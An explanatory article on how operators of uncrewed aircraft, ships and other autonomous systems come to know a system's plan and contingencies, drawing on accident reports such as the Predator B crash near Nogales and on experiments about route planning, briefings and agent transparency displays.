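# Plan awareness: how operators of autonomous systems know what the system will do next, and how that helps them intervene

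## What plan awareness is and what an operator needs it for

Plan awareness is an operator's knowledge of what an autonomous system should do next, and of what it will do by itself if something fails. The operator is the person who supervises the system and may step in. The system may be an uncrewed aircraft, a road vehicle, a ship or a software agent. The plan is the system's intended route or sequence of actions, with its timing, limits and contingencies. Operators need this knowledge because many faults look at first like ordinary behaviour happening at the wrong moment.

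The Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026) describes one such moment. A Peregrine, a 200-kilogram uncrewed surveillance helicopter, was hovering in autonomous mode at 60 feet off the stern of HMS Lancaster at the end of a patrol over the Gulf of Oman. A computer error sent it towards the water. Its pilot, Lieutenant Commander Adrian Hill, saw the descent almost out of the corner of his eye, pressed three buttons in the right order to take manual control, and commanded a full climb. The aircraft came within one or two feet of the sea.

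The crew were preparing to land the helicopter drone by hand, and the automation only had to hold it in a hover until they took over. Anyone who knew that plan could tell within the first few feet of descent that something was wrong. Someone on deck who knew only that the drone was coming back would have had no reason for alarm, since a helicopter that is about to land is expected to descend.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

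While the Peregrine hovered, Hill was exercising what engineers call supervisory control. He set goals and gave occasional commands, and automation handled the moment-to-moment control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses Thomas Sheridan's division of the supervisor's job into five roles. The supervisor plans the course of action before switching the automation on, teaches the computer how to carry it out, monitors whether the work goes as planned, intervenes to adjust or correct it, and learns from the result for the next round. Monitoring requires knowing the plan, but someone who joins at that stage, because a colleague drew up the route or the shift changed, has missed the planning and teaching through which a supervisor would normally have learnt it.

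How much the operator must know beforehand also depends on how much the machine may do without being asked. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level 5 the computer acts once the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then informs the operator as necessary, and at level 10 it ignores the operator. From level 7 upwards the scale does not guarantee any notice before the computer acts, so an operator who wants to know what it will do next must have learnt this earlier.

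Plan awareness is part of the broader idea of situation awareness. In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness*, Drury, Riek and Rackliffe (2006) call Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness the most widely accepted one. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Plan awareness belongs mainly to projection. If an aircraft is flying due north, an operator can predict from its position and speed that it will still be flying north in a minute. But if the route has a left turn in forty seconds, that prediction is wrong, and watching the current heading more closely won't correct it. The plan also helps with comprehension, because an operator can't tell that an altitude of 50 feet is too low without knowing that it should be 60. Projection also depends on wind and other traffic,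 so an operator who knows the route perfectly can still fail to anticipate an aircraft crossing it.

### Plan, mode, status and reasons

An operator can know an autonomous system's status, mode and reasons without knowing its plan. Status is the system's present condition, such as its height, speed, fuel and engine health. Mode is the control regime in force, such as altitude hold or automatic return. The system's reasons explain why it chose an action. For example, a pilot may know that the engine is healthy, that altitude hold is on and that a storm prompted the last change of course, but not know that the aircraft will stop flying level at the next waypoint.

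Mode is the easiest of these to mistake for the plan. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode confusion in automated aircraft and other systems to operators misidentifying the current mode, failing to understand how it behaves, or having difficulty with prediction. The mode label only partly helps with prediction, because an operator who reads "Follow the route" still has to know where the route goes.

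Knowing the system's reasons helps an operator judge whether to accept what it proposes. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a path planner's proposal to re-route an uncrewed aircraft when they could see why the planner had made it. Higher compliance does not show that they judged the proposals better, however, and an operator who knows why the system made its last turn may still not know its next one.

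"Plan awareness" is not a settled term, and it overlaps with several better-established constructs. Mode awareness covers what the automation is doing now and which mode it will enter next. Lyons and colleagues describe shared mental models as knowledge structures that let team members predict one another and the task. Intent transparency concerns the interface. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, writes that useful transparency includes what the system will do next and how uncertain it is. Drury and colleagues make finer distinctions, listing the aircraft's predicted position, mission, progress and logic separately. By logic they mean the programming that determines how the aircraft responds to conditions such as a lost radio link.

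None of these terms quite describes what an operator needs before intervening. An operator can share a sound mental model of the equipment and procedures without having seen today's route. Transparency describes what an interface makes available, but an operator who is looking elsewhere can miss the next waypoint even when it is displayed. "Plan awareness" is useful as a separate term mainly because it focuses on what one person knows about one particular plan.

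### The chain of intervention

An intervention is any action by the operator that changes what the system is doing, from a new instruction to full manual control. The operator first expects a certain behaviour, then notices that the actual behaviour differs, diagnoses the cause, decides whether to step in, and acts. Every step after the expectation has to fit into the time budget, which is the interval between the first detectable sign of a departure from the expected behaviour and the last moment at which intervention still helps. Hill put his time budget at a few seconds; an object dropped from 60 feet hits the ground in about two. He was able to skip diagnosis because a climb was the right response to almost any cause.

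Most interventions do not allow that shortcut. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot's console locked up and he switched control to an identical console without using the checklist. On the second console, a lever that had controlled the camera's iris now controlled the fuel valve. It was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped.

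Because the pilot knew the plan, he noticed that the aircraft was not holding altitude, but he lacked the status information to work out why. The head-up display of the second console was not showing engine data. Another display showed the engine warning among several others in no order of priority, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The NTSB concluded that a quick diagnosis should have allowed him to restart the engine.

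He next shut down the ground data terminal. According to AeroSafety World (2007), this should have started the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft climbs and flies a preset course until the link returns. That procedure is a contingency plan, which sets out what the system will do by itself after a specified failure. The aircraft began to fly the lost-link course, but the plan only covered a lost link on an aircraft that could still fly. Without an engine, this one could not climb, and it sank below the reach of line-of-sight radio.

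The NTSB also found that pilots in the programme did not know the actual initial flightpath of the aircraft in lost-link mode. This gap is especially serious because, once the link is lost, operators must rely almost entirely on the plan to know what the aircraft is doing.

Missing plan knowledge can break every link in the chain. Operators who don't know what to expect have nothing to compare the aircraft's behaviour with, so they are less likely to notice a problem even when they are watching. Drury and colleagues observed seven US Air Force trainees learning to fly the Desert Hawk, a seven-pound battery-powered aircraft that normally follows waypoints by itself. One trainee did not realise that the aircraft was stuck in an orbit. Surveillance aircraft normally fly orbits, so only someone who knew that the last waypoints were due would recognise this one as a sign of a problem.

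When diagnosing a problem, an operator who does not know which manoeuvres the system is permitted to make cannot tell collision avoidance from a runaway control. To decide whether intervening is better than leaving the system alone, the operator needs a fair idea of what it would do without intervention. To act, the operator also needs to know where to take the system. Hill brought the Peregrine to a safe height and then landed it on the deck, which had been the next step anyway. An operator who does not know the plan's limits may replace one error with another, for instance by correcting a descent with a climb that goes above the permitted airspace.

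### Good plans, bad plans and two kinds of departure

Diagnosis means working out whether the system is following a good plan, following a bad one, departing from the plan for a good reason, or departing from it because of a fault. The movement on the screen may be the same in all four cases.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a drone system design that came out of discussions with the US Navy about rescuing sailors who fall overboard. If a drone that can float finds the victim and no other drone or rescue unit is nearby, the system switches off its usual automatic return, so that when its battery runs out it lands on the water and serves as a beacon. An operator who did not know this part of the plan would think the drone was about to be lost and might fly it home, leaving the victim without a beacon.

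When the plan itself is bad, by contrast, everything can look orderly. One Desert Hawk trainee zoomed in so far on a pixelated map that he or she chose a landing zone on top of a building. A Predator B pilot entered a lost-link altitude at take-off, as the rules required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft could have flown below its approved airspace while following its settings exactly. Conformance monitoring, the automatic comparison of actual behaviour with the plan, gives no alert in such cases because there is no deviation, meaning no difference between planned and actual position, time or action. Someone has to check the plan itself against the terrain and the rules.

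A departure from plan is any behaviour that the current plan does not contain, justified or not. In the river searches that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a drone flies an assigned search pattern until its vision software detects a possible victim with enough confidence, then leaves the pattern to track the person. If the operator gave permission beforehand, the departure is authorised. The useful response is then to check the image, and steering the drone back onto its pattern would be a mistake. The Peregrine's plunge was a departure caused by a fault, and the useful response was to take control at once.

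The size of the deviation does not distinguish these cases. A drone tracking a victim may be hundreds of metres from its search pattern for a good reason, while the aircraft heading for the roof has not deviated at all. How a case is classified also depends on how much of the plan the operator has read. An automatic return on low battery is part of the plan to an operator who knows the contingencies, but an unexplained turn for home to one who knows only the route.

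### What a remote operator cannot feel or hear

*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that one of the main ways pilots of uncrewed aircraft detect a change in the aircraft's state is by noticing that it isn't doing what they expect. A pilot in a cockpit gets much of the evidence for this without looking for it, because the engine note drops, the seat tilts or the sound of the wind over the wings changes. The Predator B's pilot was in a ground station at an army airfield when the engine stopped, and so couldn't hear it stop as someone aboard would have.

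Displays therefore have to carry cues that the operator would otherwise hear or feel, and they do so only while the operator is looking at them. Grindley and colleagues cite eye-tracking work by Tvaryanas (2004) in which operators of uncrewed aircraft scanned the engine instruments less when non-visual cues were absent. The operator then loses both the sound and the prompt to look at the instruments. Hill was better placed than most remote operators because he could see the aircraft itself.

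Displays can also fail in a way that makes the comparison useless. The Predator B's consoles gave no fault message when they locked up, and a pilot might discover the problem only because some figures had stopped updating. A frozen display is worse for this comparison than a blank one, because an altitude reading frozen in level flight will keep matching a plan for level flight even if the aircraft climbs or descends.

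### Out of the loop, and surprised

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the people who most need a current picture of the process are badly placed to have one. Her paper is an argument that draws on other people's experiments and on examples mostly from process plants. She observes that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine and take over when it fails. To check the machine, the operator must know how the process should behave. In a batch process, where variables must follow a set trajectory over time, that takes special training or displays. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

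Attention is also a limit. Bainbridge concludes from vigilance research that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over is harder still. Operators who control a plant by hand keep in mind a set of predictions and decisions about it, and some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build these up. An operator who has only been watching lacks them and has to act quickly on minimum information. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Hill largely avoided it because he was already in position to take over for the landing, so his success is weak evidence of how well an operator would do two hours into an uneventful patrol.

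Automation can also hide a developing failure. A controller that compensates for the failure keeps the variables on target until it no longer can, and Bainbridge warns that the trend may not show until it is beyond control. For example, an aircraft can stay exactly on its planned route while its control surfaces deflect further and further to keep it there, and an operator who only compares its position with the plan will not see this.

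As a remedy, Bainbridge considers displaying the target values beside the actual ones. She objects that operators will not watch such a display if failures are rare, and that a computer able to generate the targets could also do the comparing. This seems right as an objection to having humans monitor for deviations. It is a weaker objection to plan awareness in general, because comparing behaviour with the plan does not reveal that the plan itself puts the landing zone on a roof. Bainbridge does leave humans a check of roughly this kind, which is to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. But she doubts that they can do even this where the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough.

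Bainbridge's operator loses touch because so little happens, but *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, by Sarter and Woods, describes an operator who supervises a machine with many functions and options. This operator must know more about the system and also track which mode it is in and what it is doing in that mode. When designers add modes without supporting this extra work, operators make mode errors. One result is automation surprise, when the operator discovers that the automation is doing something he or she did not expect. The automation may be doing exactly what its current mode prescribes. In that case the operator's expectation is wrong, and an operator who takes the controls at that moment interrupts a plan that was working.

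## Preparing the plan and briefing the operator

Operators form most of their expectations before launch, often from a plan that someone else made. For the Predator B that crashed near Nogales, the contractor Organizational Strategies designed the lost-link routes. According to the NTSB, Customs and Border Protection accepted these routes as proposed, and a pilot from the manufacturer flew the aircraft.

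### Who should make the route

One remedy would be to have operators draw the route themselves. They would have to look at the hazards, compare alternative routes and reject some, and they might remember these hazards and options later when a vehicle gets into difficulty. Barnhart (2023) tested this idea at Dalhousie University in Canada in *The Impact of Automated Planning Aids on Situational Awareness*.

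Participants supervised simulated uncrewed vehicles using a route planner with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, participants used the planner to draw the route themselves. At the middle level, it generated several routes for them to rank, and at the highest, it generated and selected a single route. Participants then watched the vehicles travel and intervened if one approached an unsafe area. Barnhart measured their situation awareness, visual attention, perceived workload and performance, and found no differences between the levels. She concluded that automating route planning may not harm situation awareness.

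Roth and Schulte (2022), at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, found a different pattern in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*. Ten military helicopter pilots each flew a simulator while commanding three drones. Ground units asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into a mission plan already under way. The pilots did this by hand in one condition. In another, a software planning agent offered them a range of workable solutions without ranking them, and in the third it proposed the one it rated best.

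Each pilot flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. Once in each mission, the simulation froze without warning, and the pilot had to mark every drone's position on an empty map and outline the area where it might be. When pilots received a single proposal, they handled requests in about a third less time than when they planned by hand, but their position errors were about a quarter larger. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty, so they seem to have known that they had lost track of the drones. When pilots chose among alternatives, they were nearly as fast as with a single proposal and placed the drones as accurately as when they planned by hand, but they rated this condition the most laborious. Roth and Schulte suggest that people who work through a decision remember both the solution and the reasons for it.

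These results conflict less than they appear to. Roth and Schulte state that none of their differences was statistically significant, although they later call two of them significant. With ten pilots and widely scattered scores, chance could have produced the whole pattern. Barnhart's experiment did not detect an effect of planning, but there may still be one.

If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is the task. Barnhart's participants settled on a route and then watched vehicles follow it, and someone who can see a vehicle heading for an unsafe area may not need to remember why the route runs where it does. Roth and Schulte's pilots had to take in changes to a plan in progress and then recall the consequences from a blank map. Expertise is a weaker explanation, because experienced pilots should find it easier than most people to take in a ready-made plan, yet it was their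 awareness that seemed to drop.

*Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration* describes a similar trade-off among people who planned low-cost paths across uncertain terrain. With more automation, they came within a few per cent of the best possible path and saved an average of 1.5 minutes, but they had poorer situation awareness and relied too readily on the computer. With less automation, their paths cost up to 35 per cent more than the best one, but they also tried variations by hand to see how the cost changed. Doing this gives an operator some idea of what would happen if the vehicle had to leave its route.

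The evidence is too limited to justify requiring every operator to draw the route by hand, especially where the computer draws a better one. Asking the operator to choose between a few generated routes is a reasonable compromise when there is time. This does not replace a briefing, because Roth and Schulte asked their pilots only where the drones were, and an operator can know that without knowing where the drones will go next.

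### How much freedom to leave the system

Someone must decide how far the system may change its route without approval. A planner can fix every waypoint, set a corridor within which the system chooses its own path, or give it only a destination and some rules. With fixed waypoints, the operator can know the next turn exactly but has to make every necessary change. With only a destination, the operator has to work out the path from the rules and the obstacles the system has detected. With a corridor, the exact path is also uncertain, but the operator can check whether the system is still inside the limits.

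*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Lynch, Banks and colleagues, reproduces a shorter counterpart of the ten-level automation scale for uncrewed ships. Under "directed" control the operator must approve a change, under "delegated" control the operator has a limited time to veto it, and under "monitored" control the ship reports it afterwards. One voyage may involve several of these levels, so the operator needs to know which one applies on each leg. Otherwise, the operator may wait for an approval request when the ship will only report the change afterwards.

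*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, Georgia Institute of Technology) compared two versions of an autopilot in a flight simulator. Twenty-eight participants played an intelligence analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft flown by the autopilot. They had to classify ships along a coast, some of which were hostile and damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range. One version flew a pre-briefed search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it round hostile ships by changing the next waypoint. The other version steered round them by itself.

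The second autopilot used a mathematical safety rule called a control barrier function. For each hostile ship, a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x is positive outside the danger zone, zero on its edge and negative inside. The autopilot may use a steering command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that equals zero when h does. Away from the zone this allows the aircraft to come closer, but at the edge h may not fall any further, so the aircraft cannot enter. Among the commands that satisfy the rule for every ship, the autopilot selects the one closest to the command û that it would otherwise have used, by minimising ‖u − û‖². An operator who knows this can expect the aircraft to stay near its intended course and to bend away from it only as far as the ships require.

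The aircraft took negligible damage under either autopilot when there were few ships. With more and faster ships, damage rose under the waypoint autopilot but stayed low for most participants under the ship-avoiding autopilot. Missions took longer with the ship-avoiding autopilot, but its results were more consistent. On a combined score for damage and time from 0 to 1, the middle half of participants' scores spanned 0.057 under heavy load, compared with 0.163 for the waypoint autopilot.

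Situation awareness seemed worse with the avoiding autopilot. Under heavy load, 44.4 per cent of participants answered an awareness question correctly with it, compared with 70.3 per cent with the waypoint autopilot. But Agbeyibor and colleagues asked only one question in each condition, and the questions differed. With the waypoint autopilot, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, to within one. With the avoiding autopilot, they had to name the least populated quarter of the search area, which may have been harder. Neither question tested whether participants knew where the aircraft would go next.

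When danger zones overlapped or ships closed in, sometimes no steering command satisfied the autopilot's rule for all of them. The autopilot then flew into a danger zone without warning, and participants who did not reroute it by hand took damage. Anyone who gives a system this much freedom should therefore tell the operator where its rule stops working. In this case, operators needed to watch the aircraft closely when hostile ships crowded together.

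Fixed waypoints needed some explanation too. Several participants complained that the aircraft did not turn at once when they told it to. The display drew its path in straight lines, but the aircraft could only turn in wide curves. An operator who doesn't know this may mistake an ordinary turn for a failure to respond.

### Contingency plans and the lost link

An operator who loses the control link can no longer correct the aircraft's course, so someone has to load a lost-link plan beforehand. The plan has to specify where the aircraft will go, at what height, how long it will wait for the link to return, and what it will do if the link doesn't return.

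The Predator B's plan was weakest on the last of these points. Each lost-link profile was a loop of set positions and altitudes, and the aircraft could not land without a link. If the link was not restored, the aircraft would fly until its fuel ran out and then crash somewhere along the route. The NTSB found that the programme had no standard safety-based method for choosing these routes and took too little account of the people and property below. It recommended giving the aircraft a safe zone in which to crash.

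Planners need to prepare for other failures as well. In June 2018 the engine of a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, failed after an oil line cracked. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident board found the approved mission plan did not include enough emergency airfields. The pilot glided the aircraft towards Rota, in Spain, for almost an hour before it crashed into the sea. Planners can look for emergency airfields before take-off, when they are under much less pressure.

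Some contingency plans work only if the operator acts at the right moment. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) describes how another Global Hawk crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021. A pilot's workstation locked up, and the aircraft headed back to base on a preprogrammed route. For the aircraft to descend as planned, the pilot had to disconnect the ground station from it before it reached the start of the approach. The pilot disconnected too late, and the aircraft began its automatic missed-approach route instead.

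A second pilot and an instructor then took over. The pilot changed the aircraft's altitude instead of giving it a new route, which left it about 4,000 feet too high at the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. Neither noticed the error or knew that, under the missed-approach logic, the aircraft needed a new route once it had crossed that point for the second time. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed into a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. "It will return to base by itself" accurately described the contingency plan but left out what the crew had to do to make it work.

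The U.S. Air Force found a similar problem in the crash of an MQ-9, a large armed drone. The aircraft lost its uplink at touchdown and automatically began to go around for another landing, but the crew did not carry out the steps they were supposed to perform at the same time.

### Who else has to know

Air traffic controllers also need the lost-link plan, because they have to keep other aircraft away from one that nobody can steer. At Nogales there were three versions of the plan. Under the FAA's authorisation for the flights, the aircraft would go to a set location and hold there. The controllers did not know this and assumed that it would fly back to its departure airport, as it had after earlier link losses. Customs and Border Protection had programmed a third route and had not told the controllers about the change.

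According to the NTSB, when the engine stopped, the aircraft began to shut down systems to save its battery, including the transponder, which sends an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar. Controllers lost the transponder signal at about 3:33 a.m. and the last faint radar echo at about 3:39. A minute later the pilot told them that he had lost the link. The authorisation required him to tell them what the aircraft would do next, but he didn't, and the controller didn't ask.

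The aircraft sank below its reserved airspace of 14,000 to 16,000 feet and crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house. The controller's supervisor still expected it to fly home and was waiting for a call confirming it had landed. After 45 minutes without a call, the supervisor did not know what to do. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and the controllers did not know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours.

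If the controllers had known the right plan, they could have warned other traffic along the aircraft's route and begun a search there. They would also have known that the aircraft was not on its way home. The supervisor kept waiting on the assumption that it was. Knowing the plan would not have restarted the engine or kept the aircraft at its planned altitude.

The controllers did not even know the version in the authorisation, so paperwork alone would not have solved this. The NTSB recommended regular face-to-face reviews in which the controllers and pilots who did the work would discuss lost-link profiles, possible emergencies and the characteristics of the aircraft. It also recommended that Customs and Border Protection train its pilots in what the aircraft would do, and where it would fly, after losing the link.

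### What a good briefing contains

The controllers at Nogales had learnt the wrong plan from previous flights. A briefing has to correct such expectations, but it can also reinforce them. Lynch and colleagues analysed the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. Before the landing, the first pilot told the second that there would be no intentional manual aborts. Lynch and colleagues think an earlier briefing may also have mentioned that aircraft sometimes drifted off the centreline of that runway. If so, the crew expected an untidy landing in a crosswind, and what they saw at first matched that expectation.

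The aircraft touched down, but its automatic landing system did not sense the ground, so it abandoned the landing and began to go around, as programmed. The crew missed the alert. Their video feed showed grass below the aircraft, and they believed it had landed there. Four seconds after the automatic abort, the first pilot ordered a manual one and saw no response. Two seconds later he cut the engine while the aircraft was 40 feet up, and it glided across a road into a tree.

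Lynch and colleagues put much of the blame on the video feed and the inconspicuous alert. It is unclear whether a better briefing would have overcome these problems in six seconds. But the crew had discussed their own aborts just before landing, and they should have covered the rule for automatic aborts then too. With that rule fresh in mind, they would have had another explanation when the aircraft did not respond to an order to abort, which is that it was already aborting.

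Shipping has a routine for sharing a plan between people who each know part of it. A maritime pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to direct its navigation through difficult waters, such as the approach to a port. *Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (Preston, 2026) describes the master-pilot information exchange, which is part of the pilot's work with the ship's master and bridge team. The exchange begins with a structured briefing when the pilot first enters the bridge and continues throughout the passage. The briefing covers essential information about the ship, the passage plan and any outside factors that may affect it.

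A briefing for the operator of an autonomous system could follow the same order, beginning with the condition of the system and its controls, including recent faults. According to the NTSB, the Predator B's console had locked up twice on the day of the accident before the aircraft took off. The crew therefore had good reason to expect another lockup in flight and to go through the console-switching checklist beforehand.

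The briefing would then cover the route leg by leg, with its heights, speeds and timing. For each leg, the operator should learn which departures from it the system may make without asking, and what would trigger them. The planner should also explain which alternatives they rejected and why. If Roth and Schulte are right that people remember a plan better when they have worked through the reasons for it, this explanation gives the operator some of what they missed by not planning the route themselves.

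The briefing should also cover the contingency plans. The operator should know what the aircraft will do if the link fails on this leg, how the flight will end if the link never returns, and what he or she must do for the plan to work. Outside factors include the weather, other traffic, and whether air traffic control has the current version of the plan.

A ship's master and pilot brief each other, and an operator's briefing should also go both ways. A planner who asks, "What will it do if we lose the link here?" can discover a wrong assumption in time to correct it. Preston found that language barriers can slow the exchange between master and pilot, and that where the pilot boards can also affect it. Operators at a remote station may face similar obstacles if the planner works elsewhere or the briefing starts just before launch.

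Briefing has to continue after launch because a plan can go out of date during the flight, as happened when one Predator B pilot did not raise the lost-link altitude. The crew should therefore review the contingency plan when the area of operation changes, and an operator who takes over mid-flight needs the current plan as well as the original briefing.

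## Choosing how much of the plan to show during operation

Operators forget parts of a briefing, and a replan makes other parts wrong, so after launch they depend on the display to know what comes next. They also seem to need the most help with prediction. Sulistyawati, Wickens and Chui (2011), in *Prediction in Situation Awareness*, tested sixteen military fighter pilots during simulated air combat. The pilots were least accurate, and most overconfident, when predicting what would happen next. Some of that difficulty probably came from opponents, whose plans no display can show. But an operator who is wrongly sure of the next turn has no reason to look it up, so the display should always show at least the next turn.

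### What a display can show

For an operator in a control room watching a drone carry a parcel across a town, the simplest thing to show is the drone's next action and when it is due. A projected path on a map shows the next turn and the route beyond it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype called FLEX-IT that draws a possible path as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it. This helps the operator tell a proposed path from the current plan.

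The display needs to show timing separately from the path, because a drone can be exactly on its path but four minutes late. If it also shows limits, such as a height band or a minimum battery reserve, the operator can compare readings with them. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which coloured blocks show how much fuel each part of the plan will use, and a red line marks the refuelling level. If a new plan would take the fuel below the line, the blocks below it turn red.

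The reasons for a plan are harder to draw. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues at NASA tested a ground station with a planner that ranked airports for airliners that had to divert (*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*). In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer. A table of factors and weights showed why: Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport, and Denver's was further away. The operator could change the weights to see whether the ranking changed, so the table showed alternatives as well as reasons.

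The display can also show uncertainty, such as a range of arrival times. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on probabilities alone, because people misjudge them, especially near 0 and 1. For example, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They suggest using ranges or graphics and training operators to read them.

### The three levels of transparency

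Chen and colleagues define transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent here is a robot or program that chooses some of its own actions. Chen and colleagues took the three levels of their situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model from Endsley's model of situation awareness.

Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and intends to do, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. For the parcel drone, a level 1 message might be "Flying to Mill Lane at 80 metres. Left turn at waypoint 6 in 40 seconds."

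Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered: "Turning left to avoid the hospital helicopter zone. The route to the right is longer and would use the battery reserve."

Level 3 covers the agent's predicted outcome, its chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast, for example, "Arrival between 14:10 and 14:14. Battery on landing 31 to 36 per cent, minimum 25."

An interface does not have to show every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, not the reasons.

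SAT's numbering can mislead a reader who knows Endsley's model. Endsley puts projection at level 3, but SAT puts the agent's plan at level 1, so the first message already lets the operator predict the turn. Because even the least transparent display shows the plan in most SAT experiments, these experiments measure what reasons and forecasts add but cannot establish how much an operator gains from seeing the plan itself.

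SAT also has no separate place for contingency plans, so a designer could fill in all three levels and still leave them out. The third level includes the likelihood of failure, but an operator also needs to know what the drone will do after a failure: "If the link fails on this leg, hold for two minutes, then land at Riverside."

### Experiments on accepting or rejecting a plan

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The first level gave basic information about the plan, the second added reasons, and the third added forecasts and their uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, outside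 information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

Participants performed better as transparency increased. At the highest level, they were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, and they were no slower and reported no more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified interface and separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, reports that performance was again best when the interface showed everything, but this time participants took longer to respond.

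Accuracy in such experiments includes both accepting correct advice (a hit) and rejecting wrong advice (a correct rejection). If 75 per cent of the advice is correct, an operator who always accepts it will be right 75 per cent of the time but catch no errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested advice of the same reliability. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 undergraduates had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A less transparent display showed how the software assessed the importance of each factor. A more transparent one also showed its calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. With the more transparent display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

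Some participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. Seeing this made no overall difference. When the software was less confident, participants rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

Earlier results with similar tasks were less encouraging. The same paper cites two studies by Tatasciore and colleagues in which greater transparency helped people accept good advice more than it helped them reject bad advice. It also cites Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), who found that greater transparency made people more biased towards the automation and worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling right advice from wrong. Loft points out that earlier studies of transparency supplied extra information together with a recommended answer, which may encourage people to agree and so partly explain these results.

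Reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), are more favourable on the whole. They find that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or more workload. But what counts as transparency depends on the work, a point for which the 2024 paper cites Skraaning and Jamieson's control-room research. Good average results across several fields therefore don't guarantee that a particular drone display will help.

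The larger problem for plan awareness is that Mercado's participants and the 131 undergraduates knew a decision was due, because the software had just shown them a proposal. An operator watching a drone in cruise gets no such prompt, and has to notice when the drone stops following a plan that may itself be sound. These experiments are therefore good evidence for showing reasons and forecasts when the system proposes a new plan, but weak evidence that the same information helps an operator notice when the system departs from its plan.

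### Experiments on what operators know and notice

Other experiments tested operators' knowledge directly. The 2018 review describes one by Selkowitz and colleagues. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They used four displays in turn and answered questions about the robot. They predicted its future state better when the display included forecasts than when it showed only the plan, or the plan and reasons. They also understood the robot's reasoning better with forecasts than with reasons alone, although the effect accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in understanding scores. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

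In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, and measured their situation awareness, mental workload and task performance. This task is closer to supervision than accepting or rejecting advice is, because the navigators had to work out what the system was doing. It still differs from noticing an unexpected change, because they had been told to study the information.

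Kaber's *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* came closer to testing whether people notice a problem. Forty-eight people who had never supervised drones each used one of three versions of a ground-station display. One of their tasks was to report when a system reading left its normal range. The most basic version showed only the reading, so participants had to remember the range or look it up in a printed document. The standard version showed the range beside the reading, and the enhanced version also displayed an alert icon when the reading left the range.

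Participants detected 81 per cent of the warnings with the poorest version, 92 per cent with the standard one and 95 per cent with the enhanced one. The difference between the standard and enhanced versions was not statistically significant, but participants took about 4 seconds to detect a warning with the enhanced version and about 10 seconds with either of the others. Showing the limit seems to have helped people detect more of the warnings, and the automatic comparison helped them detect warnings sooner.

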